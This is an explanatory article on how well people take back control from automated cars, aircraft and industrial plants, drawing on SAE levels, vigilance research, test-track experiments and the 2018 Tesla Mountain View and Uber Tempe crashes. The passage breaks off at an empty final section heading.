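# How well people take over when automation hands back control

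## What a handback asks of a person

Cars, aircraft, ships and industrial plants run under automatic control much of the time, and most depend on a person to take over when the automation reaches its limits. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard from which the motor industry takes its levels of driving automation, includes an invented example. A car is driving itself through congested motorway traffic, and emergency crews are sending everyone off at the exit because of a serious crash ahead. The car's software cannot handle this, so it signals to the person in the driver's seat, who until then had no need to look at the road. That person becomes the driver again and steers the car off the motorway.

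A handback is a transfer of control from an automated system to a person, and the person the design relies on to take over is the human fallback. Handbacks take three forms, which differ in how much help the person gets. In a handback with notice, the system asks the person to take over and keeps working for a stated time. For example, a self-driving car that loses a radar sensor asks the driver to take over, slows down and keeps driving for several seconds. In an abrupt handback, the system stops controlling at the moment it tells the person. SAE International gives the example of a lane-keeping feature that loses a camera and switches off just as it shows a malfunction message, so the driver must steer at once. In an unprompted takeover, the system gives no signal, and the person must notice that the automation is failing and step in. For example, a driver brakes after seeing that the cruise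 control has stopped holding its distance in a bend.

All three forms occur outside the standard's examples. The pilots of Air France 447 received an abrupt handback over the Atlantic in 2009. The safety operator in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had to notice the danger herself.

### Who watches the road, and who is the fallback

SAE International splits driving into two functions. The driving task covers steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The fallback is the response when something breaks or the car leaves the conditions it was built for. On SAE's scale of 0 to 5, a Level 3 system can do the driving task but not the fallback, while a Level 4 system can do both.

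| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | Car | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | Car | Car | Person in the driver's seat |
| 4, high automation | Car | Car | Car |

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes Level 2 to the public as "you drive, you monitor". Because drivers are supposed to be watching throughout, the system need not warn them before it makes a mistake, and taking over without a prompt is part of normal use.

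At Level 3 the driver may look away but must respond when the car issues a request to take over. SAE International calls this state receptivity and distinguishes it from monitoring with the example of a fire alarm, which people can hear without having been monitoring it. Receptivity also covers faults that anyone in the seat would feel. If a tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to one side, the driver is supposed to notice and take over, whether or not there is a request. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Level 3 Automated Driving* likewise warns that in rare cases, such as a mechanical failure, the feature may not issue one. Drivers are expected to take over unprompted only for faults this obvious.

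A Level 4 car performs its own fallback with a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as switching on the hazard lights, pulling onto the shoulder and parking. Some Level 3 cars can do the same when there is a clear shoulder, but they cannot guarantee it in every case, so they need a person to take over in the others.

These levels describe the roles that a manufacturer assigns. SAE International states that the assignment holds whether or not the user performs the role properly, so a Level 3 car with a sleeping driver is still a Level 3 car. The level therefore doesn't show how often the human fallback works.

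Real-world driving has not provided much evidence about Level 3 handbacks either, so what researchers know about how people handle them comes largely from experiments. Almost all the assisted-driving systems on the market are Level 2, according to TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026), a Reuters report in which some executives and experts call passing control back and forth unworkable or unsafe. As of 2025 only Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW had sold Level 3 systems, and Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025) said in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* that little is known about the safety of such systems in real traffic. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is discontinuing its system in this year's 7 Series and that analysts expect Mercedes-Benz to drop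 its own from two models. It attributes the retreat to high cost, weak demand, little usefulness to customers and slow regulation.

### Four terms for the moment itself

A takeover request is the system's signal that the person should resume control. SAE International calls it a "request to intervene", but the 2014 edition of its definitions called it a "take-over request", and researchers still commonly use that term.

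The time budget runs from that request until the system can no longer cope. SAE International requires a Level 3 system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" but gives no figure. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, says drivers need at least six seconds and probably much more, according to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *«Κενό γράμμα» η υπόσχεση για αυτοκίνητα χωρίς οδηγό έως το 2028* (2026). The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping sets a minimum of ten seconds, as Hua and colleagues report. It now allows speeds up to 130 km/h, and a car at that speed covers about 360 metres in ten seconds.

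Takeover time runs from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, to the person's first deliberate control input. Takeover quality is how safely and steadily the person controls the system afterwards. A fast takeover can still be unsafe, since a driver may grab the wheel within two seconds and swerve into the next lane. A takeover time shorter than the time budget may also be too long. With a budget of ten seconds, a driver who first touches the brake after seven has three seconds left for the manoeuvre, and whether that is enough depends on the road. Hua and colleagues found no universally accepted threshold for a safe takeover time.

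### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of why taking over is hard, predates automated cars by decades. It is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge began with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him, but succeed only in part. The operator keeps "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", rather than tasks chosen because people do them well. In practice, that means watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

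Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with very few adjustments, while inexperienced ones made it oscillate around the target. She argued that an expert who has spent years watching a screen "may now be an inexperienced one". Such a person also finds it hard to interpret the plant's response, because a strange reading could come from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also tend to be asked to take over when something is already wrong, and they should then be more skilled and less burdened than usual.

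Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

Operators also need knowledge that lasts only for a shift. Someone controlling a process keeps a mental picture of it, which includes the predictions and decisions they have made and what these imply for the next step. This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act immediately after a handback has very little of this picture to work from. A driver with ten seconds has roughly a hundredth of that preparation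 time, although a road scene takes far less time to understand than a chemical plant.

The operator must also check that the automatic system is working properly, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator. If a computer weighs more variables than a person can, and does it faster, the person cannot check each decision as it is made and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for a drifting variable, so that the drift becomes visible only when it is too late to correct. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should make their failures obvious. She also thought that a system that rarely needs help may require the most operator training, because the operator gets so little practice on the job.

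Bainbridge's paper is limited as evidence because it is five pages long and reports no new experiment. Its claims rest on other people's studies and on her knowledge of industrial plants. The step from "skills fade" to "the expert is now a novice" is her inference, which she hedges with "may". Some of the studies she cited found that automation helped. In one simulator study, control was better by hand when there was a single loop to manage but better with the autopilot in a complex cockpit. In another, pilots facing an emergency with their aircraft reported planning more deeply with the autopilot on, presumably because it freed them to think. Automation that keeps working can therefore help a person handle a crisis, and Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly when the automation itself fails and the person has to replace it.

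She distinguished failures by how fast they develop. If a process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual shutdown is usable. If a failure unfolds within a few seconds, there must be a reliable automatic response, and where none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For failures in between, an operator may "buy time" with responses practised until they need no thought. Conditional automation in cars is uncomfortably close to the fast end of that range, and the driver has usually had no such practice.

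### Four steps and their product

A human fallback has to notice that action is needed, understand the situation, choose a response and carry it out in time. Toshiyuki Inagaki (稲垣, 2018) pointed out in *レベル 3 の自動運転* that a Level 3 system that issues a takeover request depends on the driver to perceive it promptly, understand the situation correctly and take over control. If the driver misses the request or hesitates, and the system simply switches off when the time is up, neither the car nor the driver is in control. SAE International's 2021 edition describes a vehicle function that brings the car to a controlled stop in its path after the driver has failed to respond for a prolonged period.

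Write N for noticing, U for understanding, C for choosing a suitable response and A for carrying it out in time. The chance that the takeover succeeds is then

$$P(\text{success}) = P(N) \times P(U \mid N) \times P(C \mid N, U) \times P(A \mid N, U, C)$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor is the chance that someone who has noticed also understands. Each later factor is likewise the chance of completing a step among people who completed all the earlier ones.

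If a person has a 95% chance of noticing, understanding, choosing and acting in time, each given success at the earlier steps, the chance of completing all four is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%. Reaching 99% overall would require about 99.75% at each step. These figures are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. The overall success rate can be no higher than the rate at the weakest step. If a driver notices, understands and chooses perfectly but acts in time only 70% of the time, the overall success rate is 70%, and a louder takeover request will not improve it.

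The conditions matter because the steps are not independent, and ignoring this can make an estimate too low or too high. Suppose half of all drivers are alert and complete every step, while the other half are drowsy and complete each step half the time. On average, each step succeeds 75% of the time, and multiplying those averages gives 32%. The true figure is 53%, because the drivers who get past noticing are mostly alert. Ignoring lost time can instead make the estimate too high, since a driver who notices late has less time for the remaining steps. A laboratory might find that drivers with plenty of time act correctly in 95% of trials, but that figure would be too high for drivers who have already used most of their time.

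The difficulty of each step depends on the form of handback. In an unprompted takeover, noticing is the hardest step. An abrupt handback is usually easy to notice but leaves almost no time for the other three steps. Advance warning makes noticing easier and gives the person more time for the other steps, but that time only helps if they use it to look at the road.

Real behaviour is also less orderly than the formula. People with their hands on the controls often notice a mistake within seconds and correct it, so a failed step need not be final when time allows. A well-drilled response can come before understanding, as when a driver brakes first and works out why afterwards. The product is best used to locate failures, and it works as a rough estimate only where there is no time for a second try.

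### Competence at the task and competence at the handback

A driving licence, a pilot's rating or twenty years in a control room is evidence about ordinary competence, meaning how well someone performs a task while already doing it and aware of the current situation. Competence at handback is the chance that the same person gets through all four steps when they were not already doing the task, perhaps after an hour of doing something else. Evidence about ordinary competence is plentiful, and it is tempting to use it in place of evidence about competence at handback.

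SAE International's definition of a Level 3 fallback requires a person who is both properly qualified to operate the vehicle and receptive at the time. A driving test can establish qualification years in advance, but receptivity can change from minute to minute, and regulators have begun to treat it that way. China's mandatory safety standard for automated driving, published in August 2026 and due to take effect in July 2027, requires Level 3 systems to monitor the driver's ability to take over, according to 蔺 (2026), *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*. The standard also requires the automated system to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver who is already driving. The person who takes over from a Level 3 car may be just as qualified as that driver, but was free to look away until the request came.

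## Attention while the automation is working

How ready a person is to take over depends partly on what they were doing in the minutes before. Under partial automation, the driver is supposed to watch for a mistake that may not come for hours. Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the Second World War, and have found that people get worse at spotting rare events as time passes and often monitor a machine poorly once it has behaved the same way for a while.

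### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British airmen searched for German submarines on radar screens during long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more signals they missed. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised his clock test (1948). Observers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps, and had to report the occasional jump of twice the usual length. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book on tank crews and similar teams. Psychologists call this loss the vigilance decrement. Later experiments with many other tasks suggest that it is complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and that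 at least half of it occurs in the first 15.

The size of the decline depends on the task. Observers do worse when signals are rare, brief, faint, or unpredictable in time or place, and when they must inspect a fast stream of harmless events. They also detect signals less reliably by looking than by listening. Motorway driving has several of these features, but performance does not always decline in complex tasks. In experiments by Adams and his associates, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. Fisk and Schneider found no decline in tasks that several hundred practice trials had made automatic. A driver's decline could therefore be larger or smaller than the one Mackworth measured.

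Much of the decrement is a change in willingness rather than in perception. In many of these experiments, observers can still tell signals from background at the end of the session, but they want more evidence before they report one, perhaps because they have learned how rare signals are. This is a sensible adjustment. Let p be the chance that any given event is a signal. Under signal detection theory, an observer who regards a miss and a false alarm as equally bad makes the fewest mistakes by reporting a signal only when

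$$\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{signal})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{no signal})} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

If missing a signal is as bad as responding to a harmless event, and one event in ten is a signal, a response is justified only when the evidence fits a signal more than nine times better than it fits a harmless event. If one event in a thousand is a signal, the evidence must fit more than 999 times better. A driver whose car has handled every previous obstacle is in a similar position when judging whether it will handle the next one. On a road, though, the two errors are far from equally bad, because failing to brake can kill someone, while braking unnecessarily usually causes only a brief delay. The driver should therefore step in on much weaker evidence than past experience with the car alone would suggest.

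### When the automation always behaves the same way

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people monitor an automated system. In four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer, forty people tracked a target by hand and managed fuel while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. In some conditions, the routine's detection rate stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. In others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures when its detection rate was constant.

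This poorer monitoring is called automation complacency. In the same experiment, people who had nothing to do except monitor caught failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. But Mackworth's observers also had only one task and still got worse, so a single task does not guarantee good monitoring. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

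Supervising a partially automated car is officially the driver's only task. By this account, a driver who did nothing else might monitor the car fairly well, and the danger would come from other activities that the automation makes easier to take up.

### What drivers look at under partial automation

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies that compared manual driving with partial automation. Of these studies, 19 took place on roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. The pooled differences below are in standard deviations, a scale on which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

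| Outcome | Change under partial automation | 95% interval | Sign of publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 0.04 lower | 0.15 lower to 0.08 higher | Yes |
| Gaze away from driving | 0.51 higher | 0.29 to 0.73 higher | No |
| Side tasks, such as using a phone | 0.28 higher | 0.05 to 0.51 higher | Yes |

The strongest finding is that drivers looked less at the road and more at the instrument panel and at things outside the driving task. The road and simulator studies did not differ significantly on this.

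The pooled figure makes the finding on side tasks look stronger than it is. The three simulator samples showed a large increase of 0.76, while the seven road samples showed an increase of 0.11, which could be due to chance. Vasta and Biondi acknowledge that a few simulator studies probably drove the overall result.

The workload results depend on the measure used. Reaction-time tests suggested slightly more workload under automation, drivers' own ratings tended to suggest less, and bodily measures such as heart rate showed no clear difference. Slow reactions may come from either overload or boredom, which makes it hard to tell whether drivers show a vigilance decrement. Three studies found that reactions slowed more quickly under partial automation than in manual driving, while two others found signs of the opposite trend.

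Studies that followed drivers for weeks or months have had equally mixed results. Noble and colleagues recorded 19 drivers for up to a year and found that when the automation was on, they glanced off the road more often and their longest glances lasted longer. They did no more side tasks overall but were more likely to browse on their phones. Dunn and colleagues followed two groups of drivers for at least a year. One group of 30 looked away more and did more visual and manual side tasks under automation, while the other group of 120 did neither. Reagan and colleagues watched ten drivers for four weeks and found that phone handling under automation increased only in the later part of that period.

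Familiarity may explain some of the disagreement. In two road studies, by Naujoks and colleagues and by Solís-Marcos and colleagues, drivers who already had experience with partial automation spent more time on side tasks when it was on. Short experiments with new users could therefore underestimate how much owners look away after a year with the car.

### Drivers who watched and still crashed

Keeping a driver's eyes on the road does not guarantee a takeover. For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, all Volvo Cars employees, ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. After 30 minutes of highly reliable supervised automation, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. In the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object. With so few drivers, the 95%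 interval runs from about 19% to 39%.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, describe the test set-up for those 76 drivers. Each drove a Volvo XC90 on a test track near Gothenburg, at up to 70 km/h, while a safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. The researchers told every driver to supervise throughout and gave objects in the lane as an example of what the car could not handle. Sixteen drivers got these instructions in writing and 60 in classroom training.

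A test leader watched each driver on video and triggered a reminder when the driver looked away for too long or too often. Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and they got a message after five seconds without contact and a sound after ten.

The obstacle first came into view when it was about 11 seconds away, as the car passed over a crest. The car in front then hid it until it was about three seconds (60 metres) away. The automation neither braked nor gave a warning, so drivers had to take over unprompted.

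| Obstacle | Crashed, hands on wheel required | Crashed, no such requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car (an inflatable dummy) | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Garbage bag | 4 of 15 | 9 of 31 |

Requiring hands on the wheel made no detectable difference: 9 of 30 drivers crashed with the requirement and 12 of 46 without it. The crash rate was almost the same for the dummy car as for the bag, which makes it less likely that some drivers simply decided to run over the bag.

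Among those who crashed, about a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked. Drivers reacted more to the dummy car than to the bag. Of the 30 drivers who encountered the car, 29 steered, but eight still hit it, so at least seven of the eight steered too late.

### Seeing the object and seeing the need to act

After the drive, 95% of the drivers who had crashed said they had expected the automation to act, despite being told otherwise, and 77% said they had not realised they needed to act, or had realised it too late.

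Pipkorn and colleagues then compared drivers who reported high and low trust in the automation's ability to handle the obstacle. The two groups showed visible surprise at nearly the same time, a median of 7.6 seconds before the obstacle for high trust and 7.3 seconds for low trust. But low-trust drivers began steering earlier, at a median of 1.9 seconds before the obstacle compared with 1.1 seconds for high-trust drivers, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. Of the 46 high-trust drivers, 21 crashed, compared with none of the 26 low-trust drivers.

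So most drivers in both groups had noticed something, but those with high trust were slower to conclude that they needed to act. Noticing late may still have contributed to the crashes. Among high-trust drivers, those who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who did not, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Pipkorn and colleagues suggest an explanation based on prediction. As a car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle's image grows in the driver's eye. A driver who expects to brake acts on early growth, while a driver who expects the car to brake accepts more growth before concluding that something is wrong. They cite an experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which adaptive cruise control, which normally slows for the car ahead, failed without warning. Its users braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, which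 only holds a set speed. The explanation fits the timing, but the test-track experiments did not measure drivers' predictions directly.

Automatic steering may also weaken the link between seeing and acting. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that people's gaze guides their hands when they steer, and that automatic steering breaks this connection. It cites an obstacle-avoidance experiment by Navarro and colleagues, in which drivers with automatic steering looked further ahead but drove less steadily after they took back control.

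The trust result needs some caution because drivers rated their trust after the event. Someone who had just waited too long and crashed might report having trusted the car, whatever they felt beforehand. Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link as an association rather than a cause. The track also had no other traffic, and the drivers knew they were in a study with a researcher in the back seat. That could have made them more alert than usual or more confident that nothing bad would happen.

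Drivers' behaviour in the 30 minutes before the obstacle appeared gave some warning of a crash, though their gaze in the last few seconds did not. Tivesten and colleagues found that 70% of the drivers who later crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during that half hour. Drivers who responded slowly to reminders or kept an unusually fixed gaze on the centre of the road were also at higher risk.

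### What steering sensors and cameras detect

Manufacturers monitor drivers to keep them supervising the automation, usually by tracking their hands or eyes. A torque sensor measures the turning force the driver applies to the steering wheel. If it detects none for some time, the car issues a warning. When Pipkorn and colleagues wrote, European rules called for a visual warning after 15 seconds of hands-off driving and an added sound after 30. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 460 metres in 15 seconds.

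Steering-wheel torque is an imperfect measure even of whether a driver's hands are on the wheel. In interviews reported in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, drivers said they got warnings to hold the wheel while they were already holding it. One said that the system did not register a hand resting on the wheel and switched itself off, abruptly handing back control while the driver was supervising as asked. The sensor also cannot detect where the driver is looking, so a driver can pass the check while reading a phone.

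A camera aimed at the driver can track the head and eyes, so it is better at catching closed eyes or a glance at a phone. It can also apply limits on how long the driver looks away. For example, NHTSA's 2013 guidelines on in-car screens treat a task as distracting if it takes single glances of more than two seconds or more than 12 seconds of looking away in total. But a camera cannot detect whether a driver looking at an obstacle understands that the car will not avoid it. On the Gothenburg track, a person watching live video reminded drivers according to a glance rule, which is roughly what an automatic camera system does. The reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road, but 28% still crashed. Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either stop relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the car is only assisting.

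Monitoring may still have prevented some crashes, because all 76 drivers received reminders when they looked away and there was no comparison group without them. It may also help more with other kinds of failure. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers who ignored visual reminders then had to hold the wheel. Under this rule, more drivers intervened successfully when the car drifted out of its lane without warning. Having hands on the wheel helps more with a drift, which needs a small, immediate correction, than with an obstacle that the driver expects the car to avoid.

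Neither experiment measured crashes in ordinary traffic. Vasta and Biondi's 2025 meta-analysis excluded studies of interventions and pooled data on workload, gaze and side tasks rather than crashes. There is therefore better evidence that monitoring changes what drivers do with their eyes and hands than that it prevents crashes.

### Mountain View and later crashes

In March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, the company's partial automation system, left its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California. It entered the area between the main road and an exit and hit a damaged crash barrier at about 114 km/h, killing the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the driver had probably been distracted by a game on his phone and had relied too heavily on the system. The car had detected his hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds, but not in the final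 six. The board also criticised Tesla's monitoring of driver engagement as ineffective.

This driver failed at an earlier step than the drivers on the Gothenburg track, who saw the obstacle but did not act in time. The operator of the Uber test car in Tempe was also looking away before her crash. In both cases, a camera could in principle have detected that the driver was looking away.

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, closed in April 2024, found 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds beforehand, giving drivers time to respond. In 19 of these, it had been visible for ten seconds or more. In most of the crashes NHTSA analysed, drivers did not brake or steer to avoid the hazard. These counts don't show how often supervision fails, because they leave out the times when drivers stepped in successfully.

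Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 for a software update to strengthen Autopilot's warnings and checks on drivers. NHTSA opened another investigation in April 2024 into whether the update was adequate, after cars that had already received it crashed.

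## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

Unlike the private motorist who died in Mountain View, the operator in the Tempe, Arizona, crash was paid to watch the automation. On 18 March 2018, the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat of a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had modified and was testing on a fixed 18-kilometre loop. At 9:58 p.m. the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

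The software could do all the driving on the loop, but Uber was still developing it, so the operator had to watch the road throughout and take over in an emergency, as a driver must under partial automation. Uber told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake pedal.

### The last ten seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and camera recordings.

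| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 56 | None | Car starts to speed up for a higher speed limit |
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and travelling along the left lane |
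| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 63 | Bicycle | Operator starts to steer |

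The radar detected Herzberg when she was about 107 metres away, and the software tracked her but never correctly predicted her path. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its type, such as driving along a lane. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object. It gave unknown objects no goal and assumed they would stay where they were. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for more than one reading in a row, it predicted that she would travel along her lane, but she was walking across it. Its design did not allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

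The software first recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then hold back hard braking for one second, because engineers feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over. Afterwards, the car would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision without exceeding 0.71 g, about three-quarters of what the brakes could achieve on that road. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually.

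By then the car could not avoid Herzberg within that limit, so the alert sounded when she was less than four metres away. Vasquez began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h (39 mph) and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The lost second probably mattered. Based on the speeds in the table, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the suppression began. Full braking at the 0.92 g that police measured on that road would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

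### A takeover without a prompt

Uber's system sounded an early alert before the car left the mapped area, so the operator had notice of the handback. After a sudden fault, the alert came as the system disengaged, so the handback was abrupt. In an emergency like the one in Tempe, the operator had to take over unprompted, because the system gave no signal while it was suppressing the brakes. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the system alerted the driver during the suppression, but the NTSB's final report contradicts this.

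Vasquez looked back at the road about a second before impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, after she had already looked up and too late to help. To avoid the crash, she would have had to see Herzberg, realise that the car would not avoid her, and brake, all without help from the system.

Earlier in the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging. She took manual control three seconds later and switched the automation back on ten seconds after that. This illustrates how much easier it is to notice a handback that comes with a signal, though one routine handback doesn't show how reliable she was.

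Uber also expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had made an error or misclassified an object. An operator who saw Herzberg and followed this rule would first have had to judge whether the car would respond. On the Gothenburg test track, drivers who expected the car to respond steered later and crashed more often.

### Where the operator was looking

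In the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the NTSB concluded she had put her personal phone. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but it recorded no input from her in the 19 minutes leading up to the crash.

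Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road during her first loop of the evening. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Her final glance began about six seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and lasted about five seconds.

Lack of training does not explain this. Vasquez had completed a three-week course that included closed-track practice with motorised dummies that stepped out like jaywalking pedestrians. She had driven the loop 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB ruled out licensing, experience, knowledge of the system, fatigue and drugs as causes, although nobody gave her a toxicology test. Her training record could not have shown that she was not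 ready to take over.

### Could an attentive operator have avoided the crash?

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. When the radar detected Herzberg, the car was still finishing a curve, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane. It entered the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres (243 feet) from the crash site. The NTSB calculated that an operator who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. Measured from the radar detection, the limit was 3.5 seconds, so the NTSB estimated that an operator had two to four seconds to detect Herzberg and begin responding.

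The NTSB's own figures allow somewhat more time if the calculation uses distance. Let d be the distance to the crash site, v the car's speed and a its braking deceleration. The time available before full braking must begin is

$$t = \frac{d - \frac{v^2}{2a}}{v} = \frac{74 - 21}{19.7} \approx 2.7 \text{ seconds}$$

This calculation uses a speed of 44 mph (19.7 metres per second) and a deceleration of 0.92 g (about 9 metres per second squared). It is based on the NTSB's figures, but the result does not appear in the NTSB's report. The 1.9 seconds seems to come from subtracting the car's stopping time, about 2.1 seconds, from the time to impact. But a braking car covers less ground each second than one at constant speed, so the driver can start braking later. The delay before the brakes reached full force would use up some of the extra 0.8 seconds.

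Slowing down would have given Herzberg time to walk out of the car's path, even if the car had not stopped. Volvo simulated how its standard emergency braking would have responded in 20 variations of her walking speed and angle, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. In the simulation, the braking began 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, or 2.5 seconds after the car left the curve. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

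All of these calculations assume that the operator would have seen Herzberg as the car left the curve. Four nights after the crash, police placed an officer in similar dark clothing, holding a bicycle, at points along her path. A second officer, driving the same car towards the site at 8 km/h, could see the first from 194 metres away. This was easier than the real situation because the driver was moving slowly and expected to see someone. The car's forward-facing cameras show Herzberg only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at night found visibility much better than in the video. By the same arithmetic, an operator who first saw her two seconds before impact would have had about 0.9 seconds to recognise the danger and begin braking.

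In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, who has worked as an expert witness, rejects the NTSB's conclusion. He argues that many or most drivers of ordinary cars would have hit Herzberg, given the poor light, her dark clothing and the unlikely place she was crossing. He also argues that very few people supervising a reliable self-driving car would have avoided her, even with their eyes on the road, because monitoring slows their reactions.

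The Gothenburg experiments suggest that this second claim is too strong, since most of the supervising drivers avoided the obstacle. But the obstacle did not move, and the drivers had supervised the automation only briefly, with reminders to watch the road. An operator who was looking ahead and ready to act would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed. The outcome is much less certain for an operator who was looking ahead but trusted the car to brake.

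### The safeguards Uber had removed

When Vasquez began her training, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and monitored the road, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop from the passenger seat. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, after fitting a tablet that made the recording simpler. This also let it run more cars. The NTSB pointed out that the second person could have spotted a hazard and reminded the driver to pay attention. The driver also now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. Green says in *Death By Uber 3* that Uber made the change despite warnings from some employees.

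Uber also disabled Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car's brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulation, the collision warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, compared with 0.2 seconds for Uber's alert. Uber's software would not brake hard merely to make a crash less severe, so it did not fully replace Volvo's system.

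That left a single operator as the main safeguard, and Uber rarely checked whether its operators were watching. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors usually looked at the recordings only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. The true number could have been much higher, given how few checks there were. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

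Uber's self-driving unit had no safety department and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no background in safety management. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test with an operator on board, and its oversight committee for self-driving vehicles met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum.

### Changes after the crash

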